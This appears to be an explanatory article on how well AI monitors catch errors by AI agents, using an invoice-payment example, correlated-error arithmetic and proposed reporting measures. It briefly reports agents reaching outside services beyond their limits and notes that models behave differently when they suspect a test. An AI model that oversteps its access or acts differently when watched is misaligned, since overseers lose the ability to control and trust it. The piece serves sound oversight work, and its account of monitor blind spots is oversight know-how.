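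Diversity did help. A single program failed on about 387 of the million inputs on average. When three programs voted and the majority answer won, the average fell to 131, and many of the combinations never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the expected number for three would have been tiny. A majority can be wrong only if at least two programs fail together, so with an average failure rate p the expected number of failures is at most about

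$$3p^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 3 \times 0.000387^2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 0.45$$

The voting programs failed nearly 300 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A company that multiplied the error rates of its agent and its monitor as if they were independent could be wrong by a similar factor. The comparison is imperfect, because a monitor checks the agent's work instead of redoing it.

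Ghanem writes the share of work in which the agent makes an error and the monitor misses it as

$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \text{Cov}(b,t)$$

Here b is the chance that the agent makes an error on a given item, and t is the chance that the monitor would miss an error on that item. The covariance is positive if items that are hard for the agent are also hard for the monitor.

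Suppose one invoice in ten is ambiguous, perhaps because the supplier has two bank accounts. The agent gets 10% of the ambiguous invoices wrong and none of the others, so it makes 100 errors in 10,000 payments. The monitor misses 90% of errors on ambiguous invoices and 10% on the rest. A test with errors planted at random across all invoices would show a miss rate of 18%, and the manager would expect 18 of the 100 errors to get through. But 90 would get through, because all of the agent's errors are on ambiguous invoices.

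Buying the monitor from a different company is at best a partial remedy, because developers train their models on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites another recent study in which five models voted on programming problems and achieved less than half of the improvement that would have been possible if their errors had been independent.

A simple rule is often a better second check than another model. If the company keeps a list of bank accounts that suppliers have confirmed by phone, ordinary software can block payments to any other account, however convincing the invoice looks. But this rule won't stop the agent from paying the right supplier twice, and it will allow payments to a fraudster's account if someone has added that account to the list.

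### What a monitor's record should contain

Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report two measures, either to governments or in their public safety reports. The first is end-to-end detection. The company would plant known flaws across all of its agents' activity and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the people behind them. This is the planted-error method applied to the whole chain. If v is the share of work that the monitor checks, d the share of errors it flags there, g the share of those flags that reach a person and h the share that the person recognises and acts on, the share of errors caught is

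$$D = v\,d\,g\,h$$

If a monitor covers half of the agents' work and flags 83% of the errors in it, a filter passes on 90% of those flags, and a reviewer acts correctly on 80% of the flags passed on, the company catches only 30% of its agents' errors, even though it could truthfully advertise a monitor that misses just 17%.

Apollo has planted failures in real agent records to test Anthropic's auto mode and a similar OpenAI system, so it has some interest in seeing more such tests. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the people who review the monitors' flags, and such tests are routine elsewhere. American medical laboratories, for instance, have to analyse samples whose correct results only the tester knows. Reviewers' scores would probably be too high, as in airport tests with false weapons, and the researchers warn that AI models also behave differently when they suspect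 a test.

Their second measure is the time from an agent's action to the alarm, from the alarm to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In the September incident in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after the alarm. By contrast, Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that an incident in April had gone undetected for roughly three months.

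Review times can also lengthen suddenly. If an incident set off 5,000 alarms and people kept reviewing 50 a week, reviewing them all would take almost two years. They would presumably work faster in an emergency, but nobody outside the companies knows how much faster.

For the invoice company, a useful monthly record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The monitor checked 2,900 of 3,000 payments. The other 100 were in foreign currencies. |
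| Downtime | None. A test payment sent every hour set off an alarm each time. |
| Tested miss rate | The monitor missed 12 of 100 planted errors. The test used the current version and lists results by kind of error. |
| Alarms reviewed | People reviewed 30 of 45 alarms, chosen at random, and nine were justified. |
| Response time | The typical and longest times from payment to alarm, alarm to review, and review to fix |

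A test of a monitor's miss rate needs enough cases to be informative. After the security-test incidents of 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others. That result is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this search knew what the four looked like.

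The manager can use the record above to estimate how often her agent goes wrong. If nine of 30 alarms were justified, about 13.5 of the 45 probably were. The monitor catches 88% of planted errors, so the agent made about 15 errors in the 2,900 payments, or 0.5%. Just under two of those errors, or about one per 1,600 payments, got past the monitor. Human review of the larger payments would pay for itself at one error in 3,200, so on these figures she should keep a person checking them as well as the monitor. She knows nothing yet about the 100 foreign payments.

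These estimates assume that an alarm stops the payment. If the software only sends an email, and the overseer reads it the morning after the bank transfers the money, the company loses the money even though the monitor caught the error.
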